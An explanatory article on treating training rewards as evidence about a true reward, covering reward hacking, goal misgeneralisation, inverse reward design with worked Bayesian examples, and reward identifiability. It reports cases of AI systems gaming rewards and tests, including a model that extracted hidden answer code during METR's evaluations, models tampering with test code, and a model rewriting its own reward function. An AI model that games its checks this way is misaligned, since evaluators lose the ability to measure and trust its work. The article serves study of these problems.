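# Pessimistic optimisation under reward uncertainty: treating training rewards as evidence about the true reward

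## Proxy rewards, true rewards and how optimisation goes wrong

Pessimistic optimisation under reward uncertainty is an approach to building AI systems that pursue goals without being sure what the goals are. Designers commonly give a system its goal through a reward function, a formula that scores what happens, and the system looks for behaviour that scores highly. The formula rarely captures everything the designers care about. A pessimistic system therefore treats it as evidence of what they wanted, also considers every other formula that fits this evidence, and picks behaviour that would turn out tolerably even if the least favourable formula were the right one.

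The approach applies Bayesian inference to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

### Reinforcement learning on a small grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of toy environments, each at most ten cells by ten, that isolate ways in which learning systems misbehave. In one, the learning system, or agent, has to reach a goal cell, but a box blocks its way. Moving into the box pushes it one cell further. The agent loses 1 point at every time step and earns 50 points for entering the goal, which ends the episode.

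A state describes the situation, which in the grid is the positions of the agent and the box. The actions are left, right, up and down. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the choice may be random. The reward is the number the agent receives at each step, and the return is the total over the episode. Many treatments give later rewards less weight using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, but the grid has no discounting. The value of a policy is its average return, and a learning algorithm searches for a policy with high value.

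Suppose the short route to the goal takes five steps and pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A longer route takes seven steps and pushes the box sideways, to where the agent could push it back. The short route returns 50 − 5 = 45 and the long one 50 − 7 = 43, so a competent learner takes the short one. But Leike and colleagues also score the agent on a second function that it never observes, which equals the visible reward minus a penalty for leaving the box where the agent can't move it back. The penalty is 5 points if the box is next to a continuous wall and 10 if it is in a corner.

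Both functions are weighted sums of features, the form used throughout *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). A feature is a measurable property of a course of behaviour, and its weight is how much one unit of that property is worth. The reward is r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ), where ξ is the course of behaviour, φ its list of features and w the list of weights. With the features "goal reached", "steps taken" and "box in a corner", the visible reward has weights (50, −1, 0) and the hidden reward has weights (50, −1, −10).

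| Route | Goal reached | Steps | Box in corner | Visible return | Hidden return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 5 | 1 | 45 | 35 |
| Long | 1 | 7 | 0 | 43 | 43 |

A single wrong weight reverses the ranking. For a gain of 2 visible points the agent gives up 8 hidden ones.

### True reward and proxy reward

The hidden function represents the true reward, the reward function that would score behaviour as the designers intend. The visible function is the proxy reward, the function or signal that training uses. Experimenters can write down both for a toy grid. In other settings, as Leike and colleagues point out, the true reward exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designers want, and neither they nor the agent can look it up. Assuming that such a function exists is an idealisation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, explicitly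 assume that a person could in principle specify her own preferences, given sufficient time.

The true reward also does not measure harmlessness. An agent that stands still for all 100 steps of an episode on the box grid breaks nothing but gets a return of −100, far below the 35 of the agent that ruins the box. Any cautious method that avoids damage by doing nothing will therefore score poorly.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for when a proxy differs enough from the true reward to be risky to optimise. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as happens with the two routes around the box. In another of the paper's examples, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. Rewarding the robot for only the attic and the bedroom does no harm,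 because whenever one set of rooms scores higher on that proxy than another, it is worth at least as much to her. If she rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the second is worth twice as much to her.

Skalse and colleagues show that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it visits each combination of state and action, and the reward function sets the weights. Except in those two cases, some change of policy raises its value under one reward function and lowers it under the other. The result doesn't show that a given training run will find such a change, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition conservative.

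People choose proxies because they work at first. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. Optimisation moves the agent away from that policy, into situations where nobody checked the correlation and where it can break down. Skalse and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, both rewards typically rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

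### Side effects, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

The box in the corner is a negative side effect, meaning damage to something the designers left out of the proxy. The agent gets no benefit from the stuck box itself, but the route that traps it saves two steps, and the proxy gives the damage zero weight. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on their grids and found that both became quite good at earning the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden function wherever the two differed. They had expected this because neither algorithm has any way to handle the difference.

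In reward hacking, an agent scores highly by exploiting a flaw in the proxy reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the points would reflect the aim of finishing quickly. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

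Language models show a similar gap between visible and hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the 2017 grids to text. One grid rewards the agent for tomatoes that look watered, and a bucket over the agent's head makes all of them look watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points of visible reward on this grid and 3.41 points of hidden reward. The prompts described neither the objective nor the reward, so confusion may account for part of that gap. On a boat-race grid, the same model's hidden score exceeded its visible score. The training runs are stronger evidence, because the gap widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward.

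The problem now interferes with the measurement of leading systems. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust, and says the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how much a model cheats. A test score is a proxy for ability, much as a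 training reward is a proxy for the true reward, and here there was so much cheating that the score no longer measures ability.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward has no flaws. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still skilfully avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Better avoidance of hazards could explain the difference.

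A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent still acts competently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent competently followed it despite repeated penalties and scored well below an agent that does nothing.

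A better reward function fixes the side effect and the hack, by adding a term for the box or rewarding the boat for finishing. It does not help the CoinRun agent, whose reward was already right. More varied training did help that agent, and Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement once only 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the stuck box also counts as reward hacking, since the side effect comes with a higher proxy score and a lower true one. The essay *Reward Function Design* treats "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "outer misalignment" as near-synonyms, uses "inner misalignment" for goal misgeneralisation, and notes that the meaning of "reward hacking" has changed recently.

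The definitions also leave open how bad the result is. Marklund and colleagues object that a hackable pair of rewards may still produce a useful agent, and that Langosco and colleagues never formally define the "low reward" on which their definition depends. They propose two baselines. The first is the value of what would have happened without the agent. The second, usually far lower, is the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the first baseline but stays far above the second. An agent that undoes most of what people have built approaches the second, and burdensome precautions are easiest to defend against outcomes that bad.

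### Bayes' rule and the two readings of a reward

CoinRun can also serve to show how evidence about a reward works. Take an observer who sees the agent's moves and the points it receives, and who considers two hypotheses: the true reward is for touching the coin, or it is for reaching the right-hand end. Bayes' rule says how the observer should revise her probabilities:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

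The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior is its revised probability. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The denominator in Bayes' rule only makes the posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.2 for the coin and 0.8 for the right-hand end. In a training level, the agent runs right, touches the coin at the end and receives its points. Both hypotheses predict this with certainty, so the posterior for the coin is 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2, the same as the prior. It will still be 0.2 after a hundred thousand such levels.

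Now the coin lies in the middle of a level, and the agent receives the points as soon as it touches the coin in passing. If the observer allows for a 5 percent chance of a faulty record, the likelihood of this observation is 0.95 under the coin hypothesis and 0.05 under the other. The posterior for the coin becomes 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 0.83, and a second level of the same kind raises it to 0.99. The amount of evidence matters much less than whether the hypotheses make different predictions about it. The parallel with the 2 percent of randomised levels is loose, because a neural network in training does not carry out this calculation, but there too a few levels that distinguished between the hypotheses had an effect that many uniform levels could not.

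How an agent should use its reward depends on whether the reward defines the goal or is only evidence about it. Standard reinforcement learning treats the proxy as the definition of the goal, and on that reading the boat in the lagoon made no mistake. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know whether the bucket is a trick or an ingenious way of watering all the tomatoes at once, which it cannot tell from the score alone. They credit Amodei and colleagues with an earlier proposal to treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation by modelling how a fallible designer chooses a proxy.

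On this second reading, an agent can keep a set of candidate rewards that each fit the training evidence well enough to be the true one, and can work out where they differ, such as in situations involving a box in a corner or a coin halfway along a level. It can then ask its designers before acting in those situations, or choose behaviour that isn't disastrous under any of the remaining candidates.

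## Reading a training reward as evidence: inverse reward design

To infer the true reward from a proxy, an agent needs a theory of how designers choose proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate theirs with a fictional engineer, Alice, whose robot has to drive to a target. Alice expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. The robot behaves well in her tests, but is then deployed somewhere that also has lava. Her reward assigns no meaningful value to lava, so a robot that simply maximises the reward may drive straight into it.

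Alice's reward was right for the places she had in mind, so it is good evidence of how she wants a robot to treat dirt and grass, but hardly any evidence of how she wants it to treat lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term "inverse reward design" for the task of inferring the true reward from the proxy.

### From a written reward to a posterior

The central assumption is that Alice is more likely to choose a proxy when it leads to behaviour with higher true reward in the training environment. She can watch or imagine what the robot does under different proxies and recognise the good results.

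Let w* be the feature weights of the true reward and w̃ those of the proxy. A robot that follows the proxy in training collects a certain average amount of each feature, such as dirt cells and grass cells crossed. Write φ(w̃) for the list of these amounts. The likelihood of the proxy is then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(κ × w* · φ(w̃))

Here w* · φ(w̃) is the average true reward of the resulting behaviour, and κ is how competent the agent takes the designer to be. At κ = 0, she picks proxies without regard to the true reward. As κ grows, she almost always picks one that leads to the best available behaviour. To calculate φ(w̃), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she expects a nearly optimal robot, which chooses a course of behaviour ξ with probability proportional to exp(w̃ · φ(ξ)).

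The proxy's weights affect the likelihood only through the behaviour they produce in training. If Alice had added a penalty of 100 points for lava as a precaution, but the training maps contained no lava, the penalty would not change the result. This keeps arbitrary weights from influencing the result when they had no effect in training, but it also discards some of the information that a far-sighted designer puts into the proxy.

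Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior over candidate rewards w:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(κ × w · φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy that Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The listener considers what else the speaker could have said, and Z(w) similarly accounts for the proxies that Alice could have written but didn't.

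### A training map without lava

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target. The shortcut crosses two cells of dirt and two of grass, and the detour crosses six cells of dirt. The robot loses 1 point for each dirt cell it crosses. It doesn't know whether it loses 1 point or 4 for each grass cell, and gives each possibility a prior probability of 0.5. Independently, it gives a probability of 0.7 to losing nothing on lava and 0.3 to losing 10 points per lava cell. Alice chooses between two proxies, one that sends the robot along the shortcut and one that sends it along the detour, and she picks the second. Let κ be 1, and let the robot follow its proxy exactly.

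If grass costs 1 point, the shortcut is worth −4 and the detour −6, so the likelihood of Alice's choice is exp(−6) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)), or 0.12. If grass costs 4 points, the shortcut is worth −10 and the likelihood is exp(−6) / (exp(−10) + exp(−6)), or 0.98.

| Candidate reward | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −1, lava 0 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.042 | 0.08 |
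| Grass −1, lava −10 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| Grass −4, lava 0 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.344 | 0.62 |
| Grass −4, lava −10 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.147 | 0.27 |

The probability that the grass penalty is 4 points has risen from 0.50 to 0.89. The probability that the lava penalty is 10 points is 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.30, unchanged, because neither route touches lava and so every term multiplies the lava weight by zero. A different κ would change the probability for grass (to 0.57 at κ = 0.1 and more than 0.99 at κ = 3), but the probability for lava would still be 0.30. It could change only under a prior that linked the two penalties, such as one based on the assumption that people who mind about their lawns also tend to mind about lava.

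The robot's doubts about lava therefore come entirely from its prior. If the prior gave harmful lava a probability of zero, so would the posterior. Doubt alone also doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. On average over the posterior, a lava cell loses the robot 3 points, and a robot that planned with this average would cross one to avoid four cells of dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with a planner that assumes the worst of several sampled candidate reward functions.

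### The normalising constant

The example also shows why the denominator, Z(w), matters. The detour crosses no grass, so it is worth −6 under either grass weight, and the numerator is the same for both. Without the denominator the robot would learn nothing about grass, because all of its information comes from the shortcut that Alice could have had and didn't want. The denominator also prevents a candidate from gaining support just because it assigns more points to every route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting all the features by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged.

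With two proxies the sum has two terms, but real designers choose from an enormous or infinite set, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do under that proxy. Statisticians call this kind of likelihood doubly intractable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two ways round the difficulty. One is to draw a limited number of proxies at random, plan for each of them and add up only those terms. They found that it helped to include the candidate itself among the proxies. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over courses of behaviour:

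Z(w) = (Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^κ, with the sum running over all ξ

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a reward from demonstrations. The agent works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, then reasons as if it had seen an expert behave that way κ times. The more reliable it takes the designer to be, the larger κ is. In the grass example, where each route has exactly one proxy, this method gives the same posterior as the full calculation at κ = 1 and differs by less than half a percentage point at κ = 2. The two posteriors can differ more when many proxies lead to one route and few to another.

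### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on Lavaland, a collection of random grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava. They compared a robot that took its proxy reward literally with robots that used one of the two approximations to infer a posterior over the true reward, then planned for the worst case.

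In the easier conditions, the robot had a ready-made indicator for each type of terrain, and the researchers picked the proxies at random. One of these conditions reproduces Alice's story, and the posterior on the lava weight stays wide for the reason given above.

Another condition models reward hacking with two sensors that each report the terrain. In training the sensors always agree, so only the sum of their weights affects what the robot does, and the robot cannot tell from the designer's proxy which sensor she would trust if they disagreed. On the test maps, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. Some candidate reward functions give a lava cell as much reward as the target, while others give it no more than grass, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes to a cell that both sensors identify as the target. In both conditions, the robots that treated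 the proxy as evidence did better than the one that took it literally, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe them as reliable in these simple problems.

In the harder conditions, the robot no longer has the indicators. It sees only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread depend on the terrain. The designer wants to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava exists. In one version, she collects 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fits a linear formula that converts the 50 numbers directly into a reward. In the other, she trains a classifier to label each cell as target, dirt or grass, and attaches the rewards to the labels.

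With raw observations, the results followed essentially the same pattern as in the easier conditions. The robot avoided lava although nobody had given it a concept of lava. Many weightings of the 50 numbers would have produced equally good routes over dirt and grass, but they assign different rewards to the unfamiliar readings from a lava cell.

With the classifier, every robot did worse. The classifier has no label for lava, so it gives each lava cell some other label, and on a map with several lava cells there is a fair chance that it labels at least one of them a target. That hurts the literal robot directly. The inferring robot has a different problem. It infers the reward from behaviour planned over the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers, yet it has to find a linear reward that explains this behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward is.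 Finding a match is much easier when the proxy is itself linear in the raw numbers. This matters in practice because designers often define rewards on the output of a trained classifier.

The experiments score robots by the share of runs that touch lava, which is a weak measure because a robot that never moved would score perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also didn't test a robot that inferred the posterior but planned with its average, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the inference from that of worst-case planning. They point out that a robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

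Their method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot saw only the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a successor in which the agent also asks the designer questions, allows the true reward to take any form for which the agent has a prior and can approximate a posterior. This removes the restriction to weighted sums, but someone still has to supply the prior.

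### Combining proxies from several environments

One way to learn about lava is to train on a map that contains some. Designers usually look for a single reward that works on all their training maps at once, and a change that corrects the behaviour on one map often spoils it on another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment instead. They assume that, given the true reward, she writes each proxy independently of the others. The likelihoods then multiply:

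P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w)

Suppose Alice adds a second map, without grass, to the earlier example. The direct route crosses two cells of dirt and one of lava, the detour crosses six cells of dirt, and she writes a proxy that leads to the detour. If lava is harmless, the direct route is worth −2 and the likelihood of her choice is 0.018. If lava carries a 10-point penalty, the direct route is worth −12 and the likelihood is 0.998. The probability that lava carries the penalty rises from 0.30 to 0.96, and the probability that grass carries a 4-point penalty stays at 0.89. The two proxies can contain contradictory numbers for grass without changing these results, because each proxy is evidence only about the terrain on its own map.

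Ratner and colleagues tested this in two studies with people recruited online. In one, 30 participants used sliders to set the reward weights for five grid maps, both one map at a time and all five together. In the other, 60 participants did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. On average over the two studies, designing the rewards separately took 51.4 percent less time, and participants rated it 84.6 percent higher for ease of use. It also led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments, where regret is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible under the true reward.

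Ratner and colleagues plan with the average of the posterior, so these studies involve no pessimism. In a side comparison, they took the single reward that participants had written for all the grid maps together and treated it as evidence, as in inverse reward design, instead of optimising it literally. This reduced regret, though by less than separate design did. The result suggests that reading a reward as evidence helps even without worst-case planning, which the Lavaland experiments do not show.

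The advantage of separate design depends on the maps. In follow-up studies with a wider range of maps, it still reduced time by 25.7 percent and regret by 43.6 percent on average. It worked best when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two, the trade-offs became trivial, while with all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem. With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, the difference in time was no longer significant. Ratner and colleagues also found that regret was lower after training on maps where only a few weightings produce the desired route. Such maps are hard for the designer, but succeeding on them rules out more candidate weightings.

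All participants could see the route they were supposed to produce. The studies therefore test how well people translate a known goal into reward weights, and have little bearing on designers who forget about something like lava.

### The model of the designer

The calculations so far depend on the exponential formula for Alice's choices. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out that when a method infers rewards from behaviour, many combinations of a reward and a way of acting on it explain the same behaviour, and a preference for simple explanations is in general not enough to identify the right one. Even a slightly inaccurate model of how people act can lead to badly wrong rewards. Inverse reward design shares these problems because it uses the proxy only through the behaviour it produces.

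In the example, Alice's detour could mean that she wants to avoid grass, or that she doesn't and made a mistake. The value of κ determines how much weight the robot gives each explanation. If she chose at random but the robot assumes κ = 3, it will be more than 99 percent sure of a preference she may not have. Repeated errors do more damage. Someone who habitually sets the penalty for grass too high will do so on every map, but the product formula treats each map as an independent observation. With five copies of the first map, the probability that the grass penalty is 4 points would exceed 0.9999, even at κ = 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple error model leaves out systematic biases.

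*Supervised Reward Inference* recommends collecting behaviour on tasks where the true reward is known, either to fit a model of how people act or to learn the mapping from behaviour to reward directly. Ratner and colleagues' studies already collected data of this kind, since the experimenters knew the true reward and recorded the proxies people wrote for it. Such data could show which κ suits real designers and in which direction they tend to err.

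In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a reason for inferring a goal from behaviour. He was discussing a related framework in which a person and a robot cooperate but only the person knows the goal. In that setting, writing down a reward function is like sending a coded message. It can carry a lot of information, but if the two sides use different codes, there is no limit to how badly the robot may perform, and with some codes a small mismatch would make it do the opposite of what the person wants. A demonstration carries less information but is much more robust, because it relies only on people acting roughly in line with what they want. Inverse reward design can be seen as a compromise, in which the designer writes a reward function and the robot interprets it as a demonstration.

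Some formal models do not give the training environment this role. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown and random, but assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. An agent that made this assumption could not conclude that Alice left out lava because there was none on her maps.

### Evidential and constitutive readings

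Alice gives the agent a complete reward formula. In most reinforcement learning, the agent instead receives individual numbers, and each number can likewise be read as defining the goal (the constitutive reading) or only as evidence about it (the evidential reading).

*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025), a LessWrong essay, distinguishes target states, which an agent's actions aim to bring about, from a success metric, the quantity the agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. On the constitutive reading, the reward signal r is the success metric. On the evidential reading, the success metric is a hidden quantity θ, and the signal is r = θ + ε, where ε is random error.

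Suppose an agent expects θ to be around 0, with a variance of 1, knows that the error has a variance of 4, and receives a reward of 10. On the constitutive reading, the state is worth 10. On the evidential reading, if both quantities are normally distributed, the best estimate is 10 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 2, because a large error is a more plausible explanation than an extraordinary state. Standard value learning corresponds to an error of zero. An agent that cares about θ also has little reason to tamper with the signal, since that would only make its evidence about θ less reliable. This protection depends on the accuracy of the agent's model of the error. If the agent wrongly believes that the signal is almost exact, it will treat an inflated reward as almost correct.

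### The objection that networks never read their rewards

It isn't obvious that either reading describes what happens when deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network. The best-known statement of this doubt is Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). A later note limits the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the environment.

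Suppose a network controls a robot that is equally likely to pick up a piece of litter or to drive past it. The robot picks up the litter, and the trainer gives it a reward of 1. The algorithm then changes the network's internal settings, in proportion to the reward, to make picking up litter more probable. In a simple two-action policy with a step size of 1, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73. Turner describes reward as chiselling grooves into an agent's thinking. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input, and the procedure doesn't apply Bayes' rule.

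Turner concludes that trained agents will generally not come to value reward for its own sake, and that a reward function is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a statement of how good outcomes are. He responds to the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks the goal. He accepts that some algorithms provably arrive at the policy with the highest reward, but their guarantees require the agent to try everything, including actions that would destroy it.

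If Turner is right, a network that learned to drive on lava-free maps has habits, not a posterior that gives costly lava a probability of 0.30. How those habits will make it behave near lava is an open question.

The reward is still evidence about the designers, even if the network isn't what draws the inference. Any program can draw it if it has the proxy, a model of the training environment and a model of how designers choose. In Lavaland, the robot's software computes a posterior from Alice's weights and passes samples from it to a planner, which searches for a route. This isn't a policy-gradient method, so Turner's argument doesn't apply to it. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023), a later essay, accepts Turner's claims as true and important, but its title describes the people who build the systems as the ones optimising reward. Those people try out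 rewards, watch the results and keep what works, which is the process that inverse reward design models.

In deep learning, the inference is easiest to build into the training procedure. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an algorithm that weakens updates wherever the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward. The training algorithm accounts for the uncertainty, which affects the policy only through these smaller updates.

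This answers the charge of confusion, but a trainer can discount a doubtful reward only in states that occur during training. If the training maps have no lava, there is no update to weaken, and the trained network is the same as it would have been without the discount. The Lavaland planner avoids this problem because it uses the posterior on the test map, when lava is in view. To protect a neural network in the same way, the designers would have to simulate unfamiliar situations in training or deploy the posterior alongside the network, for example in a separate program that can veto its actions. Even then, a cautious training signal only shapes the policy, and the network may learn a different goal that happened to fit the training signal, as the CoinRun agent did.

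A language model might do the inference itself, since it has read about rewards and designers before reinforcement learning begins. Turner (2025), in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, concedes that he had not appreciated this, and now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will come to pursue reward directly. He still doesn't expect this to happen spontaneously, and cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One reader replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 do seem to want to "solve the task", in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended, since tampering with the test code counts as solving it. The cheating that METR observed in GPT-5.6 Sol fits this description.

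Neither Turner nor this reader describes a model that infers what its designers meant and acts cautiously where it lacks evidence. A capable language model could probably reason this way if asked. But when a model that reasons this way and one that games the tests earn the same reward in training, the policy-gradient update reinforces both equally.

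## Which reward functions the evidence leaves open

An agent that treats its training reward as evidence about the true reward usually finds that many reward functions fit it. Before the agent can plan for the worst of them, it needs a rule for which ones to include as candidates. If the rule excludes the true reward, the agent may guard against the wrong dangers. If the rule includes every reward function, every course of action is terrible under some candidate, and the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

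### Three ways to define the candidate set

Suppose the observer of the CoinRun agent now has records of 20 levels. The coin is at the right-hand end in 17 of them and halfway along in the other three. Two of those three records show the agent receiving points at the coin, while the third, from level 20, shows it receiving them at the right-hand end. The true reward is for the coin, so the level 20 record is faulty. The observer assumes that each record has a 5 percent chance of being faulty.

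She considers four candidates. The points might be for the coin, for the right-hand end, for touching anything gold, or, in a contrived case, for the coin in levels 1 to 19 and the right-hand end in level 20. The coin and anything-gold candidates have been equivalent so far because the levels contain no other gold objects. Each wrong prediction divides a candidate's probability by 19 relative to one that predicted correctly, since 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

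| Candidate reward | Prior | Wrong predictions | Posterior | Exact fit | Within 5 points of best loss | 90 percent of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.150 | 1 | 0.58 | no | yes | yes |
| Anything gold | 0.049 | 1 | 0.19 | no | yes | yes |
| Right-hand end | 0.800 | 2 | 0.16 | no | no | yes |
| Contrived | 0.001 | 0 | 0.07 | yes | yes | no |

The strictest definition admits only rewards that fit the data exactly. It suits theoretical work, where the data can be unlimited and free of unexplained faults. But in this setting, a single bad record rules out the true reward and leaves only the contrived one.

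A more forgiving definition includes in the candidate set every reward whose loss, a measure of how badly it fits the evidence, is within a chosen margin of the lowest. If the loss is the share of wrong predictions, the contrived candidate has a loss of 0, and a margin of 5 percentage points readmits the coin. This method needs no prior, but without one it gives the contrived candidate the same standing as the others. The result also depends on how common the informative situations are. With 2,000 ordinary levels and the same three unusual ones, the right-hand end would have a loss of only 0.1 percent and would fall within the margin.

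The posterior doesn't have this problem, because ordinary levels leave it unchanged. The observer can include candidates, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 90 percent. This leaves out the contrived candidate, but only because she gave it a low prior.

Cutting off the least probable candidates is risky for a pessimistic agent. In the example with Alice's training map, the robot gave harmful lava a probability of 0.30. If it had started from 0.03, the candidates with harmless lava would hold 97 percent of the posterior. A set covering 95 percent would then contain no candidate in which lava is harmful, and a planner that assumed the worst over this set would drive through the lava. Sampling, used when there are too many candidates to list, can also leave out improbable ones. Ten random draws from the posterior miss a candidate with a probability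 of 5 percent about 60 percent of the time.

Other methods use no records of this kind and admit every reward that correlates strongly enough with the proxy.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

More data does not always narrow the candidates to one reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain possible when the agent has unlimited data and a correct model of how the data is generated. They treat a data source as a function f, so an agent learning about the true reward R* observes f(R*). If another reward R satisfies f(R) = f(R*), no amount of data from that source can distinguish the two. This is harmless if the agent would end up with the same policy under R as under R*.

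Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless in this sense. So is potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward for each move from a state s to a next state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states that end the episode. Suppose there is no discounting and Φ is minus the distance to the target. The robot then gains 1 extra point for each step towards the target and loses 1 for each step away. From a start five cells away, every route to the target, however roundabout, earns 5 extra points, so their ranking stays the same.

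Adding a constant to the reward for every step is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of episodes only if they all have the same length. On the grid with the box, 2 extra points per step would raise the five-step route from 45 to 55 and the seven-step route from 43 to 57, which reverses their order.

Even rescaling can change the choice of an agent that compares candidates with each other. Suppose policy X is worth 5 points under one candidate and 4 under another, and policy Y is worth 3 and 6. The lowest values are 4 for X and 3 for Y, so a maximin agent chooses X. Halving the second candidate's rewards does not change its ranking of the policies, but the lowest values become 2 for X and 3 for Y, so the agent chooses Y. A pessimistic agent therefore needs a common scale for its candidates, and data about behaviour may not supply one.

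How much remains open depends on the source of the data. Demonstrations by a perfect expert are among the least informative, because they show only which actions are best. An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more, if the mistakes follow the exponential formula used for Alice. The same holds for people who compare pairs of behaviours. If their competence κ is 1, they prefer the better behaviour 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1 point more, and more than 99 percent of the time when it is worth 5 points more. Their error rate therefore shows the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between fragments of behaviour of any length, determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. Perfect comparisons give only an order, so an agent that knows A is better than B and B is better than C still can't tell whether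 B is better than an even chance of A or C.

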